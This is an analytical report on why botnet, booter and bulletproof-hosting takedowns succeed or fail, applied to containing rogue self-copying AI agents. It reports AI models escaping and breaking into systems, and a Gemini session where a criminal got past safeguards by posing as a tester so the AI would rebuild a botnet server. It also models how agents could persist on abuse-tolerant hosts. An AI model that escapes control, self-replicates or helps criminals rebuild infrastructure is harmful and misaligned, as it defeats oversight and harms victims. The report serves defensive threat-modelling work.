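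DanaBot reappeared about six months after police seized its servers and American prosecutors charged 16 people. When police announced their next round of seizures, TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* listed it among the malware that had resurfaced.

### Operation Endgame's repeated strikes

Police have responded to these comebacks with more takedowns. Operation Endgame, an international campaign that began in May 2024, targets the malware that ransomware gangs use to first get into a network. The campaign's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* describes its main actions up to June 2026, and later reports cover the action that November.

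| Date | Main targets | Seized or disabled |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | several botnets with millions of infected computers | botnet infrastructure; four arrests |
| May 2025 | successors of malware hit in 2024 | about 300 servers and 650 domains |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 servers |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 servers and 142 domains |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 servers and 257 domains |

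The police said the 2025 Operation ENDGAME action was aimed partly at groups that had re-emerged since the operation's first action. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) lists TrickBot and Qakbot among the programs the 2025 action hit, nearly five years after the first major action against TrickBot and almost two years after the one against Qakbot.

The June 2026 action tried to break several links in a criminal supply chain at once. Amadey infects computers and installs other malware, and StealC steals passwords from them. Microsoft had linked the two to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May. The police cleaned 14,971 of the hacked websites that spread SocGholish and froze cryptocurrency worth more than €41 million. Schurter (2026), in *Wie Ermittler mithilfe von KI 200 Server von Cyberkriminellen lahmlegen konnten*, reports that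 AI helped investigators disable more than 200 of the criminals' servers.

StealC returned within about four months, in two forms. Its seller began offering Stadia, a new program that gives criminals remote control of a computer. Varonis' *StealC Is Back, and This Time It's a RAT* found that the two programs share code byte for byte, so the seller evidently still had the source code after losing his servers. Someone had also rebuilt StealC's server network. German investigators traced the rebuilt network to a hosting company that protected criminals, according to Martin (2026) in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*. Police dismantled more than 100 StealC servers that November, again without arrests.

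Less is known about the other two, SocGholish and Amadey. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) lists three targets for the November action, and neither is among them. That is only weak evidence that they stayed down, because police choose targets for many reasons. SocGholish's operators could also have returned easily, because criminals had obtained login details for 1.4 million websites, about 94 times as many as the police cleaned, and those logins would keep working until the owners changed them.

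### What happens to attacks when police close the sellers

Seizure announcements give the number of servers and domains taken, which is a poor measure of how much crime was prevented. The best measurements come from attack-for-hire services, known as booters. For $10 to $20 a month, customers can order attacks that flood a chosen website or home connection with traffic. Many booters send misconfigured computers requests that appear to come from the victim, so the replies swamp the victim. Researchers can run decoy computers that appear to be misconfigured in this way and count the attacks that try to use them.

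Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), used five years of such records and modelled the weekly counts from June 2016 to April 2019. Their model allowed for steady growth and for seasonal peaks such as school holidays:

ln(expected attacks) = constant + trend + season + effect of the event

The FBI's action in December 2018, which closed seven working booters and included three arrests, cut attacks by an estimated 32% from the expected level (the coefficient was −0.393, and e^(−0.393) ≈ 0.68). Multiplying each drop by how long it lasted gives a rough measure of how many attacks each event prevented.

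| Event | Drop in attacks | Duration | Attacks prevented, in weeks of normal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Webstresser takedown and arrests, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
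| FBI seizures and arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

On this measure, the most effective event was the ban on booters by HackForums, where they had advertised. The ban didn't close any booters, but it left customers struggling to find a seller. Closing Webstresser, a single large booter, achieved much less.

Some of the matches behind these estimates could be coincidences, because the researchers first looked for periods when attacks fell below the model's forecast and then matched those periods to events. Differences between countries make a causal link more plausible. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell significantly in the United States and much of Europe but not in Russia, where suspects had less reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge for the operation, which Dutch police had led.

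*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) examined the December 2018 takedown using traffic between networks and also found only a temporary fall. One of the booters was soon running again under a new domain name.

Four years later, police carried out a larger operation, seizing booter domains in two waves, in December 2022 and May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied the effects in *Assessing the Aftermath*. They visited booters every week, logged visits to the seized domains, and compared attack records from two decoy networks, a security company and the booters' own published counts.

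The first wave hit 48 booters, about half of those operating. Twenty-five of the 48 came back, half of them within 19 hours. The second wave hit 11, including nine that had come back after the first. All 11 returned, with a median delay of 42 hours. After the first wave, operators took a median of eight hours to get a site running once they had registered a new domain. After the second, they took two, so they seem to have become better prepared.

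Sites that reopened under new domains received 80 to 90% fewer visits than they had at the old ones, and their traffic stayed low. But the number of attacks recovered. The first wave of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40% for six weeks at most, and the second had no clear effect. Attacks often dip at Christmas, so part of the first drop may not have been due to the seizures.

Visits were lost but attacks recovered, which suggests that the takedowns hurt individual sellers more than the market. The two largest booters, which reported over half of all attacks, survived both waves, and many small new ones opened. Data from the seized sites alone would have made the operation look like a lasting success.

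The police also tried to deter customers. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned people who registered, and bought search advertisements saying that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. During an earlier advertising campaign, in the first half of 2018, attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American targets kept rising. That campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but Vu and colleagues say its effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

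### What makes a takedown last

The most common feature of the failed takedowns is that the operators remained free. Police arrested nobody when they took down Qakbot in 2023 or StealC in 2026, and both came back. But arrests don't guarantee success, since Mozi ran for two years after its creators were arrested. They aren't always necessary either, since 23 of the 48 booters in the first wave never returned, although police announced only seven arrests. Two of the operators who gave up tried to sell their source code or find programming work. When a business is small and its profits are modest, the trouble and risk of rebuilding may be enough to make its operator quit.

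The less committed booter operators quit after the first wave of takedowns, so the second wave mostly hit people who had already shown they would rebuild. The complete recovery after the second wave may therefore be due more to which operators remained than to any weakness in the takedown operation.

Software survives seizures well because police can take every server that runs a program without touching the developer's private copy, as Stadia shows. Customers and payments are often harder to replace. When PayPal closed accounts that booters used to collect money, only 11% of vDOS's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to research cited by Collier and colleagues. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators. In Operation Endgame, police also pursued customers directly, using a seized database to find people who had paid to install malware through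 the Smokeloader botnet. They detained or questioned five of them.

Closing all of a botnet's channels also matters, but it may not be enough. The takedown of GameOver Zeus closed every channel the bots used, and its operators never recovered that network. Emotet's takedown was also thorough, but Emotet came back through TrickBot, another botnet. To prevent that, defenders would have had to remove every other botnet whose owner was willing to help.

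### Using AI to replace a control server in minutes

AI now supplies much of the skill needed to rebuild a server. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* (July 2026) analysed more than 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking criminal who used Google's Gemini through a command-line program. He controlled eight computers at a dental clinic. In March 2026, firewalls and antivirus software began blocking those computers from connecting to his control server, so he told the AI to study a migration guide it had helped him write.

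The AI had a new server running six minutes later, at 12:48, and fixed the first errors without help. But when the operator came back from a break at 14:20, none of the bots had connected. The AI worked out that some traffic was still going to the old server and told him to shut it down. At 15:22 it confirmed that all eight bots were back, 2 hours and 40 minutes after his instruction. He had been away for more than half of that time.

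The whole operation fitted into three text files of about five kilobytes. Trend Micro concludes that control servers are becoming disposable and that takedowns will have less effect, because anyone with the files and an AI that complies can set up a replacement. It recommends that defenders combine seizures with blocking on victims' networks and watch for machines trying to reconnect.

The case is weaker evidence about takedowns than it first appears, because nobody had seized anything. The operator still controlled the old server and the address his bots used to find it, both of which police would normally try to take. The AI moved a working botnet and didn't have to recover one that defenders had captured.

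Server setup was also rarely the slow part of a recovery. Human booter operators needed only a couple of hours for it, and a new version of Kelihos appeared within a day of the 2012 takeover, but rebuilding a large pool of victims took months. An AI that cut server setup from two hours to six minutes would barely shorten the recovery, though one that also found and infected new victims could shorten it a great deal.

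The model's safeguards made some difference. The AI did most of what the operator wanted after he told it he was an authorised security tester, but it refused when he asked for a program that would spread by itself across a network. When he could not get around a refusal, he moved on to other work. An agent built on an open-weight model might have no such safeguards, because its users can remove them.

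### Agents that do their own rebuilding

In an AI population, the equivalent of a botnet operator who is still free is a surviving copy of the model with access to computing. Levashov's arrest worked because one man held the skills, the contacts and the code, and prison kept him away from a keyboard. Arrest has no equivalent for AI agents because every copy has the same skills, and deleting one leaves the rest just as able to rebuild. Defenders would have to remove every copy, or enough of them that chance and ordinary removal eliminated the rest.

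However, complete removal might be more permanent for agents than for botnets. A botnet's operator still knows how to build another after police seize every server. But if defenders delete every copy of an agent, along with its instructions and saved files, the agent can't restart itself. A person would have to restart it, perhaps with weights downloaded from the internet, and police could arrest that person.

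Takedowns of rogue AI agents would lack some of what made botnet takedowns succeed. Many booter operators probably quit from fear or boredom, and advertisements frightened off some of their customers. Neither fear nor boredom is likely to affect an agent that keeps pursuing its goals. If agents never give up, nearly all of those that escape a takedown would try to rebuild, as the booters did after the second wave.

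Losing customers could still hurt agents that pay for their machines out of their earnings. Returning booters lost at least 80% of their visitors. Suppose an agent earns $1.50 an hour selling services under an established name and pays $1 an hour to rent its machine. If a takedown forced it to start again under a new name and it lost 80% of its income, it would earn 30 cents an hour and could not pay the rent for long. Agents running on stolen machines would not have this problem because they pay no rent.

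Police would also have to strike more often than they do now. Operation Endgame hit StealC twice in 2026, about 145 days apart. An agent population that doubled every 28 days (b = 0.05, m = 0.025) would grow about 37-fold in that time, so each strike would have to remove more than 97% of the agents to keep the population from growing overall. To do the same, strikes that remove 95% would have to come every 120 days. If the survivors are the hardest agents to find, later strikes will remove a smaller share. Strikes that remove only half would have to come every 28 days.

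With a faster everyday removal rate, large strikes could be less frequent. If m rose from 0.025 to 0.04, the population would take 69 days to double, so a strike that removed half of it every 69 days would be enough to keep it from growing. StealC's servers had been running again for some time before police seized them in November. If defenders had found and closed each new server as it appeared, there would have been far fewer to seize.

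## Hosting providers that refuse to remove abusers

Whoever rebuilt StealC's servers in 2026 used a bulletproof host, a company that knowingly rents servers to criminals. Such hosts have outlasted two decades of disconnections, sanctions and arrests, mostly by renting machines from legitimate companies and changing their own names. They could rent ordinary servers to AI agents cheaply. It is less clear whether they could supply many powerful processors or would keep a customer that every major government was hunting.

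### What a bulletproof host sells

A bulletproof host rents out servers and internet addresses, and charges extra for tolerating abuse, at a price that depends on the kind of abuse. *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, 2017) found that a virtual server (a share of a larger machine) cost about $10 a month for pirated material and about $250 for running a botnet. Hosts rarely accepted child sexual abuse material, terrorism or anti-government content. A long-established seller known as Yalishanda offered servers for botnets but prohibited outgoing email spam and pornography in an advertisement reproduced by KrebsOnSecurity (2019).

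Recorded Future (2021) describes bulletproof hosts that ignore complaints, warn the customer in time to move, or drag out the procedure until the complainant gives up. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* describes others that act on some complaints so that they can deny helping criminals.

Some hosts are open about ignoring abuse. Virtualine boasted on a hacking forum that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists", as Martin (2026) reports in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*. It claimed to ban terrorism and child abuse material, but American prosecutors allege that it didn't enforce the ban.

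### The McColo disconnection

Early bulletproof hosts ran their own networks, so other networks could cut them off. The best-known case is McColo, a Californian company whose servers controlled six major botnets. On 11 November 2008, the two companies that connected it to the internet, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, disconnected it after the Washington Post showed them evidence of what its customers were doing.

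Spam fell at once. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* puts the drop in attempted deliveries at about 60%, though other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers and found one reason for the disagreement. The provider's simplest filters, such as the one that rejected email to non-existent addresses, had been catching much of the botnets' spam, so anyone who counted only the spam that got past them would have seen a much smaller fall. On some days before the shutdown, the filter for non-existent addresses had stopped 900,000 messages, and afterwards it stopped about 50,000.

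The computers in the botnets stayed infected after McColo was disconnected. Four days later, McColo found a reseller that reconnected it for a few hours, and the bots began sending spam again. Spamhaus noted that many of McColo's control servers had come from Intercage, a host that had gone offline weeks earlier, and that some were already moving to Russia.

Spam started to rise again after two weeks and took four months to regain its old level (Helen Martin, *Spam levels recover*, 2009). Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reports average growth of 1.2% a day in early 2009, which would reverse a 60% fall in about 77 days. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that spam fell in 87% of the regions that sent it, but the worldwide volume still recovered.

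Later disconnections had less effect. Spam recovered within a month of the host 3FN going down in 2009, and within two days of Real Host going down, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Spammers had probably learned not to depend on one host. Defenders turned to attacking the botnets themselves, but spam stayed fairly steady because spammers could rent or build other botnets.

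### Inside a marketplace for abuse

Owning a network also made a host easy to block, because defenders could blacklist all its addresses. Many hosts therefore began reselling servers from legitimate companies, because blocking all of a company's addresses would also harm its other customers. Trend Micro describes many of today's bulletproof hosts as marketplaces that own no servers or data centres.

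The most detailed evidence on this business comes from MaxiDed, a host registered in Dominica. Dutch and Thai police seized its systems in May 2018 and arrested two men. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than seven years of MaxiDed's records. The records matched data from a police wiretap, so the operators are unlikely to have falsified them.

MaxiDed connected 14 merchants with customers. A merchant found a server for rent at a legitimate hosting company, added a markup and chose which of 12 kinds of abuse to allow. MaxiDed listed the offer under its own name, handled the payment and took 20%. The merchant rented the server when a customer ordered it. Merchants used 394 hosting companies, in most cases apparently without a formal reseller agreement.

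The markup was smaller than researchers had expected. The median dedicated server cost $146 a month if the provider allowed abuse and $95 if it didn't. The medians for virtual servers were $35 and $25. The table shows that prices rose with the risk, though some of the difference may be due to better machines.

| Riskiest activity allowed | Median monthly price | Median rental period | Shut down early |
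|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 16% |
| File sharing, streaming, pornography | $67 | 92 days | 18% |
| Private relays and download servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% |
| Link spam, gambling, counterfeit medicine | $108 | 61 days | 20% |
| Scanning the internet for targets | $164 | 46 days | 15% |
| Sending traffic with forged addresses | $174 | 31 days | 19% |

MaxiDed gave its customers little protection. They paid in advance and lost the rest of the rent if the legitimate company shut down their server. In one exchange, MaxiDed demanded a $300 "abuse fee" to turn a suspended server back on. Customers with risky businesses rented for short periods and treated servers as disposable.

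The shares in the last column cover rental periods of different lengths, so they don't show how much the daily risk of shutdown differs. If the risk was constant and every rental ran for the median period, companies shut down about 0.7% of the servers in the riskiest group per day (−ln(1 − 0.19)/31), compared with 0.2% of those used for file sharing. At 0.7% a day, a server would last almost five months on average. An agent that copied itself every 20 days would make about seven copies in that time.

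That removal rate applies to customers whom few people were trying to find. It is a rough measure of how legitimate companies handle routine abuse when they don't know they are renting machines to criminals.

MaxiDed made surprisingly little money. It took in $3.4 million and had about $280,000 left to cover staff and offices. It lost money in 2017 and 2018. Part of the reason is that its operators never paid for about $400,000 worth of servers they used for DepFile, their own file-sharing service. DepFile, a major hub for child sexual abuse material, made about $4.4 million in profit. The operators may have valued MaxiDed mainly as a source of cheap servers.

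Noroozian and colleagues looked for points at which defenders could have disrupted the business:

- **Legitimate hosting companies.** Fifteen of them supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers sold, but merchants could have switched to hundreds of others.
- **Merchants.** Two of them made 89% of the abuse-tolerant offers. Outsiders couldn't see that they existed, though, and seizing MaxiDed left them free to sell elsewhere.
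- **Payments.** MaxiDed depended heavily on one payment service, WebMoney, in its early years. It gave up PayPal in 2018 after years of difficulty and had added eight cryptocurrencies by then.
- **Costs.** Profits were so thin that even a small rise in costs might have made the business fail.

The researchers concluded that the best remaining options were to raise such hosts' costs or to seize the whole platform, though police can't do that often. Blacklists had caught only a small fraction of the abuse. The evidence comes from one company whose records end in 2018, so other hosts may have been more profitable or protected their customers better.

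### Finding resellers inside legitimate networks

Defenders could avoid blocking a whole legitimate company if they knew which of its addresses a criminal reseller controlled. Hosting companies sometimes publicly register the blocks of addresses they assign to customers. Alrwais and colleagues combined these entries with records of the domain names that had pointed to each block, and trained a program to recognise 14 signs of a criminal reseller. For example, its customers' domains come and go quickly, and it tends to use every address it has paid for.

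In tests on blocks the team had already labelled, the program found 98% of the malicious ones, and 1.5% of its detections were wrong. The team then scanned the register over nine months and found about 39,000 malicious blocks in 3,200 networks. But the program detected only a third of the blocks where the team had bought bulletproof hosting itself.

Detection was also slow. Blocks that the first scan missed took 130 days on average to show enough activity to be detected. Hosts often moved their customers before then, and domains that moved between blocks survived for 6.7 months on average. An agent population that doubled every 28 days would grow about 25-fold in 130 days.

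According to MaxiDed's records, 76% of a sample of its servers at reputable companies had no register entry separating them from the company's other addresses, so this method could not have singled them out. The method would probably be even less effective against AI agents, because it depends mainly on domain names and an agent that only runs a model may not need one.

Hosting companies know who pays for each server, but some do very little to check customers' identities. Alrwais and colleagues applied to two reseller programmes under an invented identity and had servers within days.

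### Sanctions and new names

Governments have recently tried to cut bulletproof hosts off from money and business partners. Financial sanctions freeze a company's assets and forbid people in the sanctioning country to deal with it, but they don't shut down its servers. The four main cases of 2025 had different outcomes.

Intel 471, a security company, reported that after sanctions on Zservers, a seller announced on a criminal forum that it would take no new orders but would still serve existing customers. On 1 July 2025, the United States sanctioned Aeza Group, which had hosted the Lumma password stealer. Silent Push, which tracks criminal infrastructure, then saw Aeza move to another network.

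Stark Industries moved before its sanctions took effect. It had opened two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and became a frequent source of attacks and disinformation, as KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports. A timeline by webhosting.today (2026) shows how little the European Union's action surprised its owners:

- On 8 May 2025 a news outlet reported that the owners were on a forthcoming sanctions list.
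- By 16 May they had transferred Stark's network to a new company, PQ Hosting Plus.
- On 20 May the EU announced the sanctions.
- On 29 May the business announced its new name, THE.Hosting.

GreyNoise, a company that records internet scanning, then watched the malicious traffic move from PQ Hosting Plus to a Dutch company, WorkTitans, between August and November. The scanning patterns stayed the same, so the move did little to hide the operation from people watching its traffic, but it meant that the sanctions named the wrong companies. The sanctions had also missed MIRhosting, a Dutch company central to Stark's network.

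Dutch investigators arrested two people and seized about 800 servers in May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Dutch FIOD Dismantles Sanctions-Evasion Bulletproof Hosting Network* (2026). That was a year after the sanctions, so an agent population on those servers would have had a year to copy itself elsewhere.

Alexander Volosovik, known as Yalishanda, ran Media Land. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the company in November 2025 for supporting ransomware gangs. His service kept running for about five months, then collapsed in April 2026. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) cites a Russian court record showing that he was under house arrest in a case about illegal payments, and his regular customers left. The timing suggests the arrest did far more damage than the sanctions, although the sanctions may have weakened the business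 first.

American authorities continued with criminal cases in July 2026, when they unsealed charges against three Russians and their hosting services over attacks that caused more than $62 million in losses (Law360, *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*). In October they seized Virtualine's domain (US Department of Justice, *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation*, 2026). Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the illicit payments that researchers tracked in 2026 (Kapko, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, 2026). Seizing a host's domain takes its website offline but doesn't by itself disconnect its customers' servers, and Virtualine traded under at least five other names.

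These actions have changed who sells bulletproof hosting more than they have reduced the supply. Intel 471 expects smaller newcomers to replace the dominant sellers, and a survey by Silent Push describes a surge in the number of providers. Both companies sell information about such threats, so they have some reason to emphasise growth. But having more small hosts could help defenders if the newcomers are less reliable.

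### Hiding behind household devices

Criminals can also hide where a server's traffic comes from by using a residential proxy network, which routes the traffic through household devices so that it appears to come from an ordinary home IP address instead of a data centre's. Some networks pay people to share their connections, while others use devices without their owners' knowledge.

In July 2026 the FBI and Google disrupted NetNut, one of the largest of these networks. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the network used more than two million devices. Its software came hidden in cheap Android televisions, streaming boxes and unofficial apps. In one week of June, Google saw 316 groups of attackers use the network for activities such as password guessing and advertising fraud.

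The FBI seized hundreds of domains. Google closed the accounts that NetNut used to control devices, disabled apps that contained NetNut's software, and had Android warn users of those apps. Google said this removed millions of devices from the network. NetNut's main sales website stayed up at first, but the servers that controlled the devices were down.

NetNut also let other companies sell access under their own brands, and Google believed that many popular proxy services were reselling access to NetNut. Taking down NetNut itself could therefore disrupt many sellers at once, whereas disrupting one brand would have achieved little.

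A proxy can't run an agent's model, but it could make the agent harder to detect, since hosting companies and websites that block known criminal addresses usually accept home connections. Losing the proxy would expose the agent's real address or force it to find another service, but somebody would still have to remove the agent.

### Would these hosts serve AI agents?

An agent that calls a company's model through an account can run on a cheap virtual server, which bulletproof hosts already sell. Four in five of MaxiDed's abuse-tolerant offers had no buyers, so there was plenty of spare capacity. However, a bulletproof host couldn't stop the model company from closing the agent's account.

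An agent that runs a large model itself needs a more powerful machine. Noroozian and colleagues describe a trade in ordinary dedicated and virtual servers and don't mention graphics processors. Their records end before the boom in AI hardware, so the records are weak evidence about what bulletproof hosts can supply in 2026. A host that resells servers would have to get the processors from legitimate companies, which have good reason to watch such expensive machines closely.

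The markup could also matter more for these agents. Suppose, as before, that a suitable processor costs $1 an hour, that an agent earns $1.50 an hour and that starting a copy takes a week's rent. An agent renting from an ordinary company could fund a copy every 14 days. If a bulletproof host charged 40% more, the agent would keep 10 cents an hour and could fund a copy every 98 days. With a 54% markup, it would lose money. At the 40% markup, defenders could stop the population growing by removing agents within 98 days on average, but the 0.7% daily removal rate estimated from MaxiDed's records would be too low to achieve even that.

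Whether a host would accept a rogue agent depends partly on whether it knew what it was renting to. MaxiDed's customers paid in advance, often in cryptocurrency, and its staff mostly cared about complaints. An agent that attracted few complaints might look like any other customer. Hosts' past behaviour is mixed evidence of what they would do if they found out. Many refused terrorism and anti-government content, probably because it would anger the authorities they depended on. But Media Land served ransomware gangs that several governments were hunting, and Virtualine allegedly ignored its own bans.

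A determined search would also put pressure on the companies that supply the host's servers or connections. If a bulletproof host resells servers, the legitimate company that owns them can switch them off, whatever the host has promised its customers. If the host owns its network, other networks can disconnect it, as they did with McColo. Disconnection would stop an agent from spreading or earning money, but a copy running its own model could continue on the isolated machine and resume those activities if the host got back online. To stop that copy, police would still need to seize the machine or persuade someone to turn it off.

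MaxiDed's 20% fee on a typical $146 server came to about $29 a month, so a host has little reason to risk prison by resisting such pressure. The fee is also too small to cover checking who the tenant is, so a host might drop a rogue agent as soon as police pointed it out and still rent to the next copy the same day.

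## Who carries out takedowns, and how long detection takes

Defenders often understand a botnet long before they can act against it. No single organisation controls all the servers, domain names and infected machines that a botnet uses, so most takedowns need a coalition. The best-known coalition, the Conficker Working Group, took 12 weeks to form against a worm that had infected about a million computers in its first five weeks. Taking down AI agents would need a different coalition, built around cloud companies and AI developers. The main American proposal for an AI shutdown power would not reach copies that had left their developer's control.

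### How defenders divide the work

In the Sality operation, which was typical, CrowdStrike ran the sinkhole while police in four countries acted against the domains. According to the US Department of Justice, the Shadowserver Foundation then worked with internet providers and national response teams to identify infected machines and warn their owners.

Other takedowns follow much the same pattern. Security companies and academics analyze the malware. Registrars, and the registries that run whole domain endings such as .com, can suspend a domain name or point it at a sinkhole. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit sues botnet operators to get control of their servers and domains. Only police can seize property or arrest people, but they often rely on companies to tell them what to seize.

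### The Conficker Working Group

Defenders had tried registering a botnet's domain names in advance shortly before they used this method against Conficker. Srizbi, a spam botnet, lost its control servers when McColo went offline in November 2008. The security company FireEye worked out which names the bots would look up next and registered them before the operators could. This kept the operators out for about two weeks, but then FireEye could no longer afford the registrations and the operators took the botnet back. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history based on interviews with 15 of the group's members, describes Srizbi as a failure that showed the method could work.

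Conficker appeared the same month. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour probed the sensors of SRI International, a research institute. By nine the next morning, the figure was 115,000 an hour. Microsoft issued an alert a day later. The first version generated 250 domain names a day. Researchers worked out the formula for the names fairly easily, and by December the security company F-Secure was using it to sinkhole some of the bots.

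Blocking all the names was harder because somebody had to pay to register them. Piscitello (2010) reports in *Conficker Summary and Review* that one small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 names a day at its own expense. On 28 January 2009 it asked for help from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. ICANN agreed to waive its fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. Many of the people who needed to cooperate happened to be at a conference in Atlanta the following week, where they agreed on a plan. When Microsoft announced the group on 12 February, the group's members had registered all of Conficker's names for the next ten days.

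Conficker's author responded quickly. Four days after the announcement, researchers found a version that could receive updates without looking up a domain name. Conficker C followed within weeks, set to generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April under 110 endings, most of them run by national registries. The group had less than three weeks to recruit those registries. ICANN's staff found that some of its contact details for them were wrong, and some registries refused to block names without a court order. One accused ICANN of threatening it. But most registries cooperated, and the Rendon Group reports that defenders blocked all the names on 1 April.

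In March, members missed two or three domain names, and nearly a million computers upgraded to Conficker C. Computers with the earlier versions could try all 250 names each day, so a single missed name could let Conficker's author reach almost every bot that was online. Conficker C gave defenders 200 times as many names to block, but each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so a missed name would expose only about 1% of the bots that day.

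The author could also get around the blocking through the peer-to-peer network in Conficker C, which began installing a spam program and fake antivirus software on 7 April. Both ran until early May. No new version has appeared since.

Almost everyone interviewed thought the group had kept the botnet's author from controlling most of it. This is probably right but hard to prove. The Rendon Group notes that the author didn't seem to try very hard and might have been scared off by the publicity. Members called their attempts to clean up infected computers an "absolute failure", with at least five million still infected. Nobody identified the author, despite a $250,000 reward from Microsoft.

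The American government did little to help. It had funded SRI's analysis of the worm, but one member of the group described the government's role there as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Its computer emergency team did not join the mailing list until mid-March.

Volunteers did most of the work, many of them at night and on weekends. By late March at least 300 people were on the mailing list, and some members worried that Conficker's author was reading it. When asked what they would have told themselves a year earlier, members most often said to prepare for a longer fight. Several thought that two or three paid staff might have prevented some mistakes. Members disagreed about whether they could have handled two such worms at once. One said that Zeus had grown so large partly because everyone was working on Conficker.

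### Court orders and warrants

The Conficker group could only ask for cooperation, but a court can compel it from companies within its jurisdiction. In the United States, a company can sue a botnet's unknown operators as "John Does" and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order without warning them, so they have no time to move. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it or replace it with a longer injunction. Microsoft first used this method in February 2010, when a federal court in Virginia ordered the .com registry to cut off 277 domains belonging to the Waledac botnet. Microsoft used a similar order against TrickBot ten years later.

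The FBI generally needs a search warrant to change anything on the infected computers themselves. Until December 2016, a federal magistrate judge could usually authorise searches only in one of the country's 94 court districts, which made a warrant for a nationwide botnet impractical. Since then, an amended rule has let one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more districts. The FBI used the new rule against the Kelihos botnet in 2017. It normally has to carry out these warrants within 14 days, which may be why it needed nine of them to delete the PlugX malware.

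Neither tool works well across borders. An American judge can disable a .com name worldwide, because the registry is in Virginia, but can't give orders to a registry in Russia. FBI warrants for cleaning computers cover machines in the United States, so other countries have to authorise their own cleanup. Some anti-hacking laws also restrict defenders. Rodney Joffe, who led the Conficker group for a time, complained in 2009 that a Canadian law against running programs on other people's computers also prevented researchers from releasing software to disable malware.

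Even a cooperative court may be too slow. Piscitello points out that when malware generates new domain names every day, waiting one day for a court order can hamper the response. CrowdStrike presents its action against Glassworm as proof that defenders can cripple a botnet without "years of judicial process". But without a court, nobody independent checks the targets first. The Conficker group occasionally took legitimate websites offline by mistake, though it restored them quickly when their owners complained.

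### Noticing, understanding and acting

A takedown can be slow because nobody noticed the botnet, because nobody knew how to stop it, or because the people who could stop it had not agreed to act. The dates for four botnets help separate these causes. The third column gives the latest date by which researchers had analysed the software or its communications. They may have done so earlier, so the delays could be longer than shown.

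| Botnet | Active from | Analysed by | Coordinated action | Delay after analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | November 2008 | December 2008 | February 2009 | about 2 months |
| Glassworm | early 2025 or before | March 2026 | May 2026 | at least 10 weeks |
| GameOver Zeus | 2011 | November 2012 | May 2014 | 18 months |
| Sality's peer-to-peer network | 2008 | November 2012 | August 2026 | nearly 14 years |

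Conficker was easy to notice because it searched aggressively for new victims. Most of the delay in responding to it came from finding money and recruiting registries. Glassworm ran for more than a year before its takedown. Its date in the table comes from CrowdStrike's own detection rules, the earliest of which it last changed on 13 March 2026. CrowdStrike may have spent the next ten weeks preparing to disrupt all four of the botnet's channels at once.

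The 14-year figure for Sality overstates the delay in acting, because part of that time went on finding a method that worked. Researchers understood the botnet's protocol in 2012 but couldn't remove the most trusted machines from the bots' lists. The table is also a small sample of botnets that defenders eventually took down, so it can't include any that nobody has noticed.

Hosting companies can act much faster when someone tells them exactly what to remove. In the Cobalt Strike operation, police gave providers the addresses of 690 copies, and 593 were offline by the end of the week, equivalent to removing about a quarter of the remaining servers each day. Companies shut down MaxiDed's riskiest servers at only about 0.7% a day, probably because nobody had given them the addresses. For ordinary servers, then, finding the abuse seems to take far longer than removing it.

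A company can miss abuse that causes little visible trouble, even when it has every reason to look for it. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) says that OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for four days in July. It also says that Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models, dating back to April, only when it reviewed old tests after OpenAI's disclosure.

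These delays matter because an agent can keep copying itself until someone removes it. Suppose each agent makes a copy every 20 days, and defenders need 12 days to notice an agent, 10 to work out what it is and 5 to get it switched off. Each agent would run for 27 days and make 1.35 copies on average, so the population would grow. If defenders could recognise later copies without the 10 days of analysis, each copy would run for 17 days and make 0.85 copies on average, so the population would shrink. If agents changed so much that defenders had to analyse each one afresh, the population would keep growing.

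Forming a coalition after agents had started to spread would also give them time to multiply. A population that doubled every 28 days would grow nearly eightfold in the 12 weeks that the Conficker group needed. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026), the fullest statement of the case for persistence, warns that there may be little time between the first agents that can support themselves and the first that are hard to shut down.

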